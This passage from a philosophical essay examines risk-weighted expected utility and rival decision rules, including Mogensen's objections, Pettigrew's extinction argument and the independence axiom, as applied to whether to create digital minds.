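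Mogensen shows the difference by splitting the Allais gambles between two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, who have the same wealth and the same convex risk function. One of 100 tickets comes up at random, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E: Afryea | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Gamble E: Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble F: Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
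| Gamble F: Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Under E, Afryea gets gamble A from the original paradox and Beom-seok gets gamble D. Under F, Afryea gets B and Beom-seok gets C. Both have the usual Allais preferences, so both prefer F. But whichever ticket comes up, E and F give out the same two prizes, swapped between the two people, so the total is the same. Risk-weighting the total makes E and F equally good and permits E, which both people would reject.

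Mogensen thinks that someone who cares about justifying risks to each person must prefer F. This preference can't come from the value of the outcomes, because F's outcome is no better than E's whichever ticket is drawn. It therefore conflicts with *consequentialism*, the view that only the value of outcomes determines what we ought to do. This is awkward for Pettigrew, whose argument addresses longtermists who accept such a view. Nebel had already objected in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) that Buchak's approach can override unanimous preferences.

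Kowalczyk and Venkatesh draw a different lesson from a similar case. They ask how we could justify imposing a burden on a third party to get a policy like F instead of one like E, when the two differ only in who receives which benefit. They think the most promising response is to deny that people's preferences about risk reflect their best interests.

Mogensen's distinction matters for the two plans to create a million minds. Suppose every mind is as cautious as Buchak's limit allows, and the same minds would exist under both plans. Risk-weighting the total, as before, favours creating them if the risks are independent but not if the minds share one fate. Adding up each mind's own risk-weighted prospect instead gives about −290,000 for both plans, because making the risks independent doesn't change any one mind's chance of misery.

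### People who exist in only some outcomes

The last step of Mogensen's argument is that we can't always add up individual prospects. If someone exists in only some of an act's outcomes, their prospects are undefined on his view, and so is any sum that includes them. The REU of total welfare is still defined, but he has already argued that it is the wrong measure of respect for people's attitudes.

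We could count only the people who are certain to exist. He considers this reasonable, but almost nobody in the distant future is certain to exist, so the attitudes to risk of those who are would be largely irrelevant to the long-run future.

Another repair is to work out each person's prospects on the assumption that a particular population exists, add them up, and then apply REU to the different populations. Mogensen uses an example from Timothy Luke Williamson to show what goes wrong. There are three equally likely states, and everyone has the risk function r(x) = x²:

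| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | doesn't exist under gamble G, 1 under gamble H |

H differs from G only in that Csaba has a life worth living in state 3, so H shouldn't be worse than G. But the method assigns G a value of 6.67 and H a value of 4.56.

Under G, each state has a different population, so the method uses the totals of 4, 10 and 10. Under H, states 2 and 3 contain the same three people, so the method merges them into one event. There, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10 or 0, which is worth only 2.5 to a cautious person. Csaba has an even chance of 1 or 0, which is worth 0.25. The event's value is therefore 5.25, although total welfare would be 10 or 11. Mogensen knows of no principle that avoids such results while still respecting people's attitudes to risk when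 the population is fixed.

### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) argues that we have to justify our choice of risk function to the people affected, but not necessarily the act itself. Utilitarianism sets the goal of maximizing total welfare, but it doesn't specify how much risk to take in pursuing that goal, just as it doesn't specify which probabilities to use when people with the same evidence reasonably disagree. We can fill that gap with an attitude to risk that we can justify to everyone, without changing what we count as valuable.

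Suppose Asa and Bea can either get 2 units of welfare each for certain or take a gamble in which the stock market determines who gets 5 and who gets nothing. Both are cautious and prefer the certain 2. But the gamble yields a total of 5 instead of 4 whatever the market does, so a utilitarian chooses it under any attitude to risk. Pettigrew would tell them that they were each considering their own welfare, while he was considering the total.

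Mogensen replies that if several risk functions are equally good for pursuing the best outcomes, a consequentialist has no reason to prefer the one that the affected people share. A duty to use theirs must come from an independent ideal of respect, and any convincing ideal of that kind would also require F for Afryea and Beom-seok. E and F both maximise the REU of total welfare under the risk function that Afryea and Beom-seok share, and would do so under any other, so this is no defence of E.

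His reply is convincing for Afryea and Beom-seok, because giving them what they both prefer doesn't reduce total welfare. It is less decisive for Asa and Bea, because following their preferences reduces it by one unit. Mogensen undermines the claim that respect for digital minds' own attitudes to risk requires people to be cautious about creating them. Even if he is right, people may have other reasons to be cautious.

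### Minds that welcome the gamble

The parents in Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example influence a child's attitude to risk only by choosing where to live, whereas a developer might be able to choose a digital mind's attitude directly through training. None of these philosophers discusses this possibility, so applying their principles to it extends their work.

Suppose the stakes are equal and the minds have a 30% chance of flourishing. Creating them has an expected value of −40. But if the developer gives the minds the bold child's risk function, r(x) = √x, the gamble is worth about +10 by their own attitude to risk. They would approve of any such gamble with more than a 25% chance of flourishing. With r(x) = x^0.1, the required chance falls to about 0.1%.

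Under the Risk Principle as Buchak states it, the developer could claim to know the minds' attitude to risk because it chose that attitude, and could therefore claim to be entitled to use it. Buchak might dismiss the more extreme attitude as unreasonable, though she leaves open whether we must use an unreasonable attitude when we know someone has it. The kind of average Pettigrew proposes wouldn't prevent the manipulation either. If there were a trillion bold copies and eight billion cautious humans, the humans would have only about 7% of the weight even if each human counted ten times as much as a copy.

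The minds' approval doesn't improve their prospects. They still have a 70% chance of suffering, and their suffering is still worth −100, because REU treats the value of an outcome separately from the attitude to risk. Training that made the minds suffer less would improve their prospects, since it would reduce the downside itself. Their approval is also no evidence that this gamble is acceptable, since the developer could have produced the same approval for almost any gamble.

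Approval isn't consent either. Buchak doesn't decide whether her principle should require knowledge of a person's attitude, actual consent or hypothetical consent. With designed minds, the developer can meet the first and last of these requirements but not the second. It knows that the minds are bold and can truthfully say that they would have agreed, but they never had a chance to refuse.

Nobody chooses their original attitude to risk. Genes and parents shape it in humans, and we still let a bold adult take up mountaineering. This is a good reason to give an existing digital mind a say in the risks it faces, such as an experimental upgrade. But respecting a mountaineer's choices doesn't mean her parents would have been right to conceive her at a 70% risk of a miserable life, even if she would have taken that bet herself.

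Designing minds to be cautious causes the opposite problem. If the chance of flourishing is 70%, creating digital minds has an expected value of +40. But minds whose caution is near Buchak's limit would value the gamble at about −20, so they would judge their own creation reckless even if they all flourished. A developer could make the project right or wrong by changing the minds' attitude to risk, without changing the odds or how good any life would be.

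A developer could also use Bykvist's solution to justify a worse design. As with the city and the suburb, the solution could rank bold minds above timid ones even if the bold minds would be slightly worse off in every outcome.

To prevent this, we could judge every design by one fixed attitude to risk that doesn't depend on how the minds turn out. For group decisions, Buchak mentions always using the most cautious reasonable attitude or always maximising expected value. But we couldn't justify a fixed attitude by deferring to the people affected, which was the original reason for the Risk Principle. At a 70% chance of flourishing, we would abstain under the cautious attitude but create the minds if we maximised expected value, so we need a reason for choosing between them that doesn't come from the minds' own preferences.

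## Whether adopting these rules is principled or ad hoc

A fixed attitude to risk would stop developers from manipulating the verdict, but whoever picks the attitude could still pick it to get the verdict they want. A critic may suspect that anyone who cites a catastrophe-averse rule against digital minds has chosen the rule in this way, perhaps because they dislike the idea of conscious machines.

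### Origin, tuning and consistency

Someone's use of a rule is ad hoc if they adopted it because of what it implies about creating digital minds, adjusted its details to get that result, or drop it when they face a similar choice elsewhere.

All four rules were developed for other problems. Wald and Savage were writing about statistics, Buchak about choices such as Allais's lotteries, and lexical views come from reflecting on torture. But people can still choose a rule because they like its answer. In the original example, with equal stakes and a 90% chance of flourishing, maximin favours abstaining, minimax regret is indifferent, and someone near Buchak's limit would create the minds. A person who tried each rule and kept maximin because they liked its answer would fail the origin test, whatever the rule's history.

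Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is the easiest rule to tune, because the user chooses a whole function. The remedy is to choose it before thinking about digital minds. In the power family, someone who values every dollar equally and took the safer lottery six times in Holt and Laury's experiment before switching has a k between about 1.6 and 2.3. With equal stakes, they should abstain if the chance of flourishing is below 64% and create digital minds if it is above 74%. To abstain at 90%, they would need a k above 6.6, but with that k they would have kept choosing the safer lottery even when the riskier one offered an 80% chance of $3.85.

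Such lotteries can't settle how someone should weigh very rare extremes, so some room for tuning remains. Extending the theory may add more. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends Buchak's formula, and a user could adjust each added degree of freedom.

The other rules have fewer settings. A follower of maximin can add or delete possible states, and a follower of minimax regret can change the list of designs or decide that missed flourishing doesn't count as a loss. Someone with a lexical view has to say how bad suffering must be to take priority. They would pass the tuning test if they set that threshold by considering human and animal suffering and then applied the same threshold to machines.

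Maximin and lexical priority are the rules people apply least consistently. Hardly anyone who uses them to argue against creating digital minds also refuses to cross the street or drive to a pharmacy. Restricting maximin to choices that meet Rawls's conditions is principled, since Rawls wrote them for another purpose, but the user then has to give up maximin wherever the conditions fail. The lexical view has no equally good restriction. Any child might one day suffer agony, so someone who thinks that no happiness could justify the smallest added risk of agony can't easily approve of having children.

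For REU, consistency matters only if one risk function covers all of a person's choices. Armendt discusses whether it does in *On Risk and Rationality*. If people could use one function for money and another for digital minds, REU could justify nearly any decision about digital minds. So people who use REU should at least treat gambles the same way when their stakes and odds are alike.

### The independence axiom

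Passing these tests wouldn't make a rule rational. The main argument against REU is that it violates a principle whose closely related versions are called the *independence axiom* and the *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, if two acts have the same outcome in some states, changing that shared outcome should not affect which act is better.

In Allais's lottery, gambles A and B both pay $1 million on tickets 1–89, while C and D both pay nothing on those tickets. On the remaining eleven tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. So anyone who prefers B to A should also prefer D to C. People who prefer B to A but C to D let the prize on tickets 1–89 affect their choice, although it is the same for both gambles in each pair.

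The principle is appealing because only one ticket comes up. If ticket 95 is drawn, the prize on ticket 12 doesn't affect what the chooser receives. Buchak replies that a chooser can reasonably care about the shape of the whole gamble. In *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed describes her as rejecting "global neutrality", the idea that improving an act's outcome in one state by a fixed amount always adds the same value, whatever the act yields in other states. On her view, raising the worst outcome can matter more than raising the best one, and which outcome is worst depends on the other outcomes.

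Buchak's *Replies to Commentators* (2017) also cites evidence that people endorse this reasoning on reflection. In a 1968 study by Kenneth MacCrimmon, participants made the Allais choices and then said which of two written justifications was more logical. In the first experiment, 40% made the typical Allais choices, but 80% preferred the argument for them. In the second, only about 50% preferred it. Many people evidently find the reasoning attractive, but this doesn't show it is correct.

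Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, defended the orthodox view, arguing that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. He described each outcome together with the gamble that produced it, so the same prize can have different values in different gambles. If this worked, a risk-averse person could abstain from creating digital minds and still claim to maximise expected value.

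Buchak shows in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that the redescribed values are peculiar. In an example with outcomes originally worth 3, 5 and 6, the redescribed values are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now has the lowest value. Subtracting 3 from all the original values changes no preferences, but it changes the order of the redescribed values. Applied to digital minds, redescription would also have the strange implication that a flourishing population was worth less if it had been unlikely to flourish.

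Pettigrew also argues that cautious valuations are less accurate. Suppose a bet on heads and a bet on tails of a fair coin each pay 100 or nothing. Someone with the risk function r(x) = x² values each bet at 25, while its expected value is 50. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0. The squared errors add up to 6,250 for the cautious valuations and 5,000 for the expected values, so the cautious valuations are further from the truth either way. Buchak answers that this argument concerns estimates and doesn't show that the cautious person ever chooses an act that is worse than an alternative in every state.

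The axiom is less of a problem for the other rules. Lexicographic expected utility, which scores extreme suffering separately from everything else, satisfies it, except in versions that round or ignore small risks. Under maximin, changing a shared outcome can turn a preference into a tie but can't reverse it.

### Paying not to find out

The violation can also affect how people behave over time. Suppose there is a 40% chance that machines can feel, and a 90% chance that they would flourish if they could:

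| | The machines feel nothing (60%) | The minds flourish (36%) | The minds suffer (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 0 | +100 | −100 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For someone near Buchak's limit, creating the minds has an REU of about −2.9, so they abstain. Suppose a laboratory then offers a free and perfectly reliable experiment that would reveal whether machines can feel. Nothing is at stake if machines can't feel, but if they can, creating the minds has an REU of +52 and this person will want to go ahead.

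They can foresee that if they accept the experiment, they will create the minds whenever machines can feel, and they now value that gamble at −2.9. They would therefore give up as much as 2.9 units of value to stop the experiment. Someone who maximises expected value would never give up anything to avoid information like this.

This result is awkward for opponents of digital minds who, like Metzinger, want to reduce our ignorance about artificial suffering, because in this case a cautious person wants to preserve that ignorance.

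Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note that Buchak defends such behaviour by arguing that free information can mislead. In this example the experiment's result would be true, but in one case in ten, acting on it would create minds that suffer. The defence explains why someone might fear the result, but not why they would trust their present judgement over the better-informed one they would make later.

Alternatively, the cautious person could accept the experiment and resolve to abstain whatever it shows, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. They would then have no reason to give anything up to avoid learning the result. But if the experiment shows that machines can feel, they still turn down a gamble now worth +52 to them because of the possibility that machines feel nothing, which they now know to be false.

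Buchak had claimed that one could defend REU with either resolute choice or *sophisticated choice*, in which people predict their later decisions and plan around them. According to Buchak, the philosopher R. A. Briggs argued that sophisticated choice can't provide this defense.

A related argument is meant to show that risk-averse people pass up guaranteed profits. In an example by James Joyce, Jacob values every dollar equally and has the risk function r(x) = x². One bookmaker offers to sell him a bet that pays $1 with probability 0.3 for 10 cents. A second bookmaker will then buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Considering each offer alone, Jacob would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and would sell it for no less than 51. He therefore refuses both offers and misses a guaranteed profit of 40 cents.

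Buchak replies that if Jacob knows both offers are coming, he should compare whole plans instead of considering each offer alone, and choose to accept both. If he doesn't know about the second offer, he never knowingly turns down free money. This is a good answer, but it commits a risk-averse person to evaluating each choice together with the others they expect to face.

### When every outcome is itself a gamble

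A gamble's REU can depend on how finely its outcomes are described, as well as on a person's other choices. Replacing an uncertain outcome with its average doesn't change a gamble's expected value, but replacing it with its own REU can change the gamble's REU. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) gives the example of equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. With r(x) = x², this gamble has an REU of 5/9. If we merge the two worse outcomes and give the merged outcome its own REU of 1/4, the total falls to 4/9. Buchak therefore applies her theory only to outcomes described finely enough to include everything the chooser cares about.

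Thoma and Weisberg argue that this requirement undermines her main example. Someone who receives a million dollars might still fall ill or lose it all in a lawsuit, so even the guaranteed million is a gamble. They replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives, centred on the prize's original value (0, 1 or 2) and with a standard deviation of 0.2. With r(x) = x², the guaranteed million has an REU of 0.887 and the riskier gamble 0.900. The theory no longer gives the preferences that motivated it, and none of the other power functions they tried restores them. With a standard deviation of 0.1, some functions do, but a spread that narrow fits only someone almost certain that life with the million would be better than they could have expected without it.

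Buchak offers two replies. The first is that money mainly protects people from the worst outcomes, so the curves should be lopsided, and she finds lopsided curves that give the Allais preferences with r(x) = x² and less extreme certainty. The second is that she thinks people take the thought experiment at face value and treat a million dollars as a fixed good. Their reasoning would then support her theory even if it doesn't fit real money. The second reply is stronger, but in making it Buchak concedes that the theory might rarely differ from expected value in practice.

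The objection carries over to digital minds, because abstaining doesn't guarantee a future worth 0. Suppose the rest of the future will be worth +1,000 or −1,000, with even odds, whatever people decide about digital minds. The minds have a 70% chance of flourishing, worth +100, and otherwise suffer, worth −100. For someone near Buchak's limit, creating them has an REU of about −20 when considered alone. When the rest of the future is included, creating them has an REU of about −655 and abstaining about −667, so the same person now creates them. The minimum chance of flourishing this person requires to create them falls from 76% to about 65%.

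Background uncertainty weakens the case for abstaining from a modest project, but it has little effect when digital minds would account for most of the value in the future. If the rest of the future were worth only +10 or −10, for example, the required chance would stay at about 76%. In that respect, digital minds suit Buchak's theory better than Allais's lottery does.

### Many gambles or one

The economist Paul Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused but said he would accept a hundred such bets, since he would then almost certainly come out ahead. *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* applies REU to these bets for someone who values every dollar equally and has r(x) = x². One bet has an REU of −$25, while a hundred have about +$4,005, not far below their expected value of $5,000. This person would accept any series of three or more bets.

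The paper objects that life contains many small gambles, and that a person who plans across all of them, as Buchak's reply about Jacob requires, will choose almost exactly as if maximising expected value. If people may instead consider their gambles one at a time, the theory's verdict depends on how they group them. They could then choose the grouping that gives the verdict they want, which would fail the tuning test.

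Creating digital minds may amount to a single gamble rather than many independent ones. Suppose a hundred independent projects each have a 70% chance of yielding +1 and a 30% chance of yielding −1. Together they have an REU of about +33 for someone near Buchak's limit. If a single design instead determines the outcome for all the minds, yielding +100 or −100 with the same odds, the expected value is still +40 but the REU is about −20. Copies of one program are much closer to the single design, so pooling within the project doesn't help.

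Evaluating several large gambles together might make them acceptable. Humanity may face other equally large choices, such as whether to settle other planets. Suppose each choice is an independent gamble with a 70% chance of gaining 100 units of utility and a 30% chance of losing 100. Two such gambles have a combined risk-weighted expected utility (REU) of about −12, and three have about +5. Someone who expects at least three such choices, and plans for all of them together, should accept every one.

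Pooling the three gambles works only if they are independent, and a permanent dictatorship could ruin all three at once. People must also be able to carry on after a failure, but digital suffering on a vast scale might leave them unable or unwilling to take the other gambles. So the pooling argument is much weaker here than for Samuelson's colleague. But someone who abstains still has to defend the prediction that "we only get one try."

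### When expected value gives no answer

A more positive argument for departing from expected value is that it might not rank our options at all. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, illustrates the problem with the *Pasadena game*. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the outcome is worth 2ⁿ/n, counted as positive when n is odd and negative when n is even. Multiplying each value by its probability gives the series

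1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Adding these terms in a different order can produce any total, so the game has no expected value. Any option with even a tiny chance of leading to the game has no expected value either. If we can't rule out that something like it will happen in the far future, and we count all future lives equally, we can't say whether creating digital minds has a higher expected value than not creating them.

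Wilkinson thinks people could resist this version, perhaps because they know nobody will ever play such a game. He finds another argument more compelling. He considers a time so distant that we have no specific evidence about what will happen after it, and models the value of that future as a sum over isolated, reproducing clusters of civilisation. He argues that our evidence then supports a similarly troublesome spread of possible values.

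One way out is to replace expected value with a risk-sensitive theory. *The unexpected value of the future* (Wilkinson 2022), an earlier version of the paper, presented this as a surprising argument for risk aversion. If the argument succeeded, it would easily pass the origin test, since it has nothing to do with digital minds. But Wilkinson does "not ultimately endorse" this route. He prefers to extend expected value theory so that it can rank the problematic options, which would leave people free to be risk-neutral.

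Even if he is wrong about that, the argument wouldn't support the kind of caution that favours abstaining. With r(x) = x², the Pasadena game's good outcomes contribute only a finite amount, because their weights shrink much faster than their values grow. The bad outcomes alone add up to minus infinity in an expected-value calculation, and this function roughly doubles the weight of the rarest ones, so the game's REU is minus infinity. If creating and abstaining both carried some chance of the game, both would be infinitely bad and the theory couldn't rank them. Maximin couldn't rank them either, because the game has no worst outcome.

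To avoid this, a risk function would have to give less weight to both very rare catastrophes and very rare triumphs. Wilkinson therefore writes about finding the right profile of both risk aversion and risk seeking. A person with that profile would worry less than usual about a remote chance of mass digital suffering.

### A human settlement with the same payoffs

A plan to settle distant planets with trillions of humans who would not otherwise exist offers a test of consistency. If their lives have the same chance of going well as the digital minds' lives, and the stakes are the same, each of the four rules must give the same verdict on both projects. This is because none of the rules depends on what anyone is made of. In discussing humanity's future, Pettigrew says that artificial minds and settlement beyond Earth affect his argument in the same way.

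Many people who would abstain from creating digital minds might welcome the settlement. To be consistent, they need to identify a difference between the two cases in the odds, the stakes or how the risks combine.

Some differences between space settlement and creating digital minds are easy to defend. We know a good deal about what makes humans miserable, and settlers could complain, whereas digital minds might suffer without anyone noticing. What happens to settlers on one of a hundred planets might also be largely independent of what happens on the others. At a 70% chance of success, someone near Buchak's limit could then approve of the settlement, valued at +33, and reject a single digital design, valued at −20. But they would also have to approve of digital minds with a hundred independent designs and reject a settlement under one all-powerful government.

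Pettigrew's fear that people will treat artificial minds like livestock may be another difference. The same fear would apply equally to a settlement built on slave labour, so it isn't a prejudice against machines.

Giving happiness much less value in digital minds than in humans is harder to defend. Without an independent reason for the difference, the lower value serves only to produce the verdict.

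### Whether the price is human extinction

Pettigrew's model raises the same question about humanity. He argues for the Quiet End Foundation from four premises: the right choice is the one the correct decision theory favours; REU is that theory; people should apply it with their own attitude to risk but with morally correct values; and, for a moderately risk-averse person, doing so favours hastening extinction. Anyone who uses REU in the same way to reject digital minds already accepts the first three. To avoid his conclusion, they have to dispute his figures or limit which choices the theory applies to.

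Disputing the figures is legitimate because the fourth premise depends on them. With equal stakes, someone near Buchak's limit who gave digital minds a 60% chance of flourishing and humanity a 90% chance would value the gamble on digital minds at −47 and the gamble on humanity at +52. They could abstain from creating digital minds and still want humanity to survive, if they could defend the gap between 60% and 90%.

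The figures also change if the existence of intelligent life has value beyond any pleasure or pain. In Pettigrew's model, at k = 1.5, adding about 0.6 trillion units to every future without early extinction would be enough to make the Happy Future Fund the better choice. If that value comes from there being *some* intelligent life, humanity already provides it, and digital minds would add none. If it comes from each intelligent being, a vast digital population would have a great deal of it, so the argument for preventing human extinction would also strengthen the case for creating digital minds. Pettigrew doubts that existence has such value. He thinks we prize intelligent beings for what they might create and enjoy, and that potential goes unfulfilled in the miserable future.

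A person can also deny that decision theory settles everything, and might hold that duties to existing people rule out some options before anyone compares REUs. Pettigrew considers a duty to past generations, who made sacrifices so that humanity could continue, and answers that they surely wanted it to continue in a good condition. His answer doesn't apply to the duty not to kill people or ruin their lives, which would rule out most ways of hastening extinction. People accepted that duty long before anyone worried about machines, and abstaining from creating digital minds breaks no duty of this kind.

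But this only limits what people may do. Someone who shares Pettigrew's figures and attitude to risk must still think it would be better if humanity came to a painless end. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh concede in a note that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options, but they object that there are better ones. Maximin has the same implication even without Pettigrew's figures, since a billion years of human misery is possible only if humanity survives.
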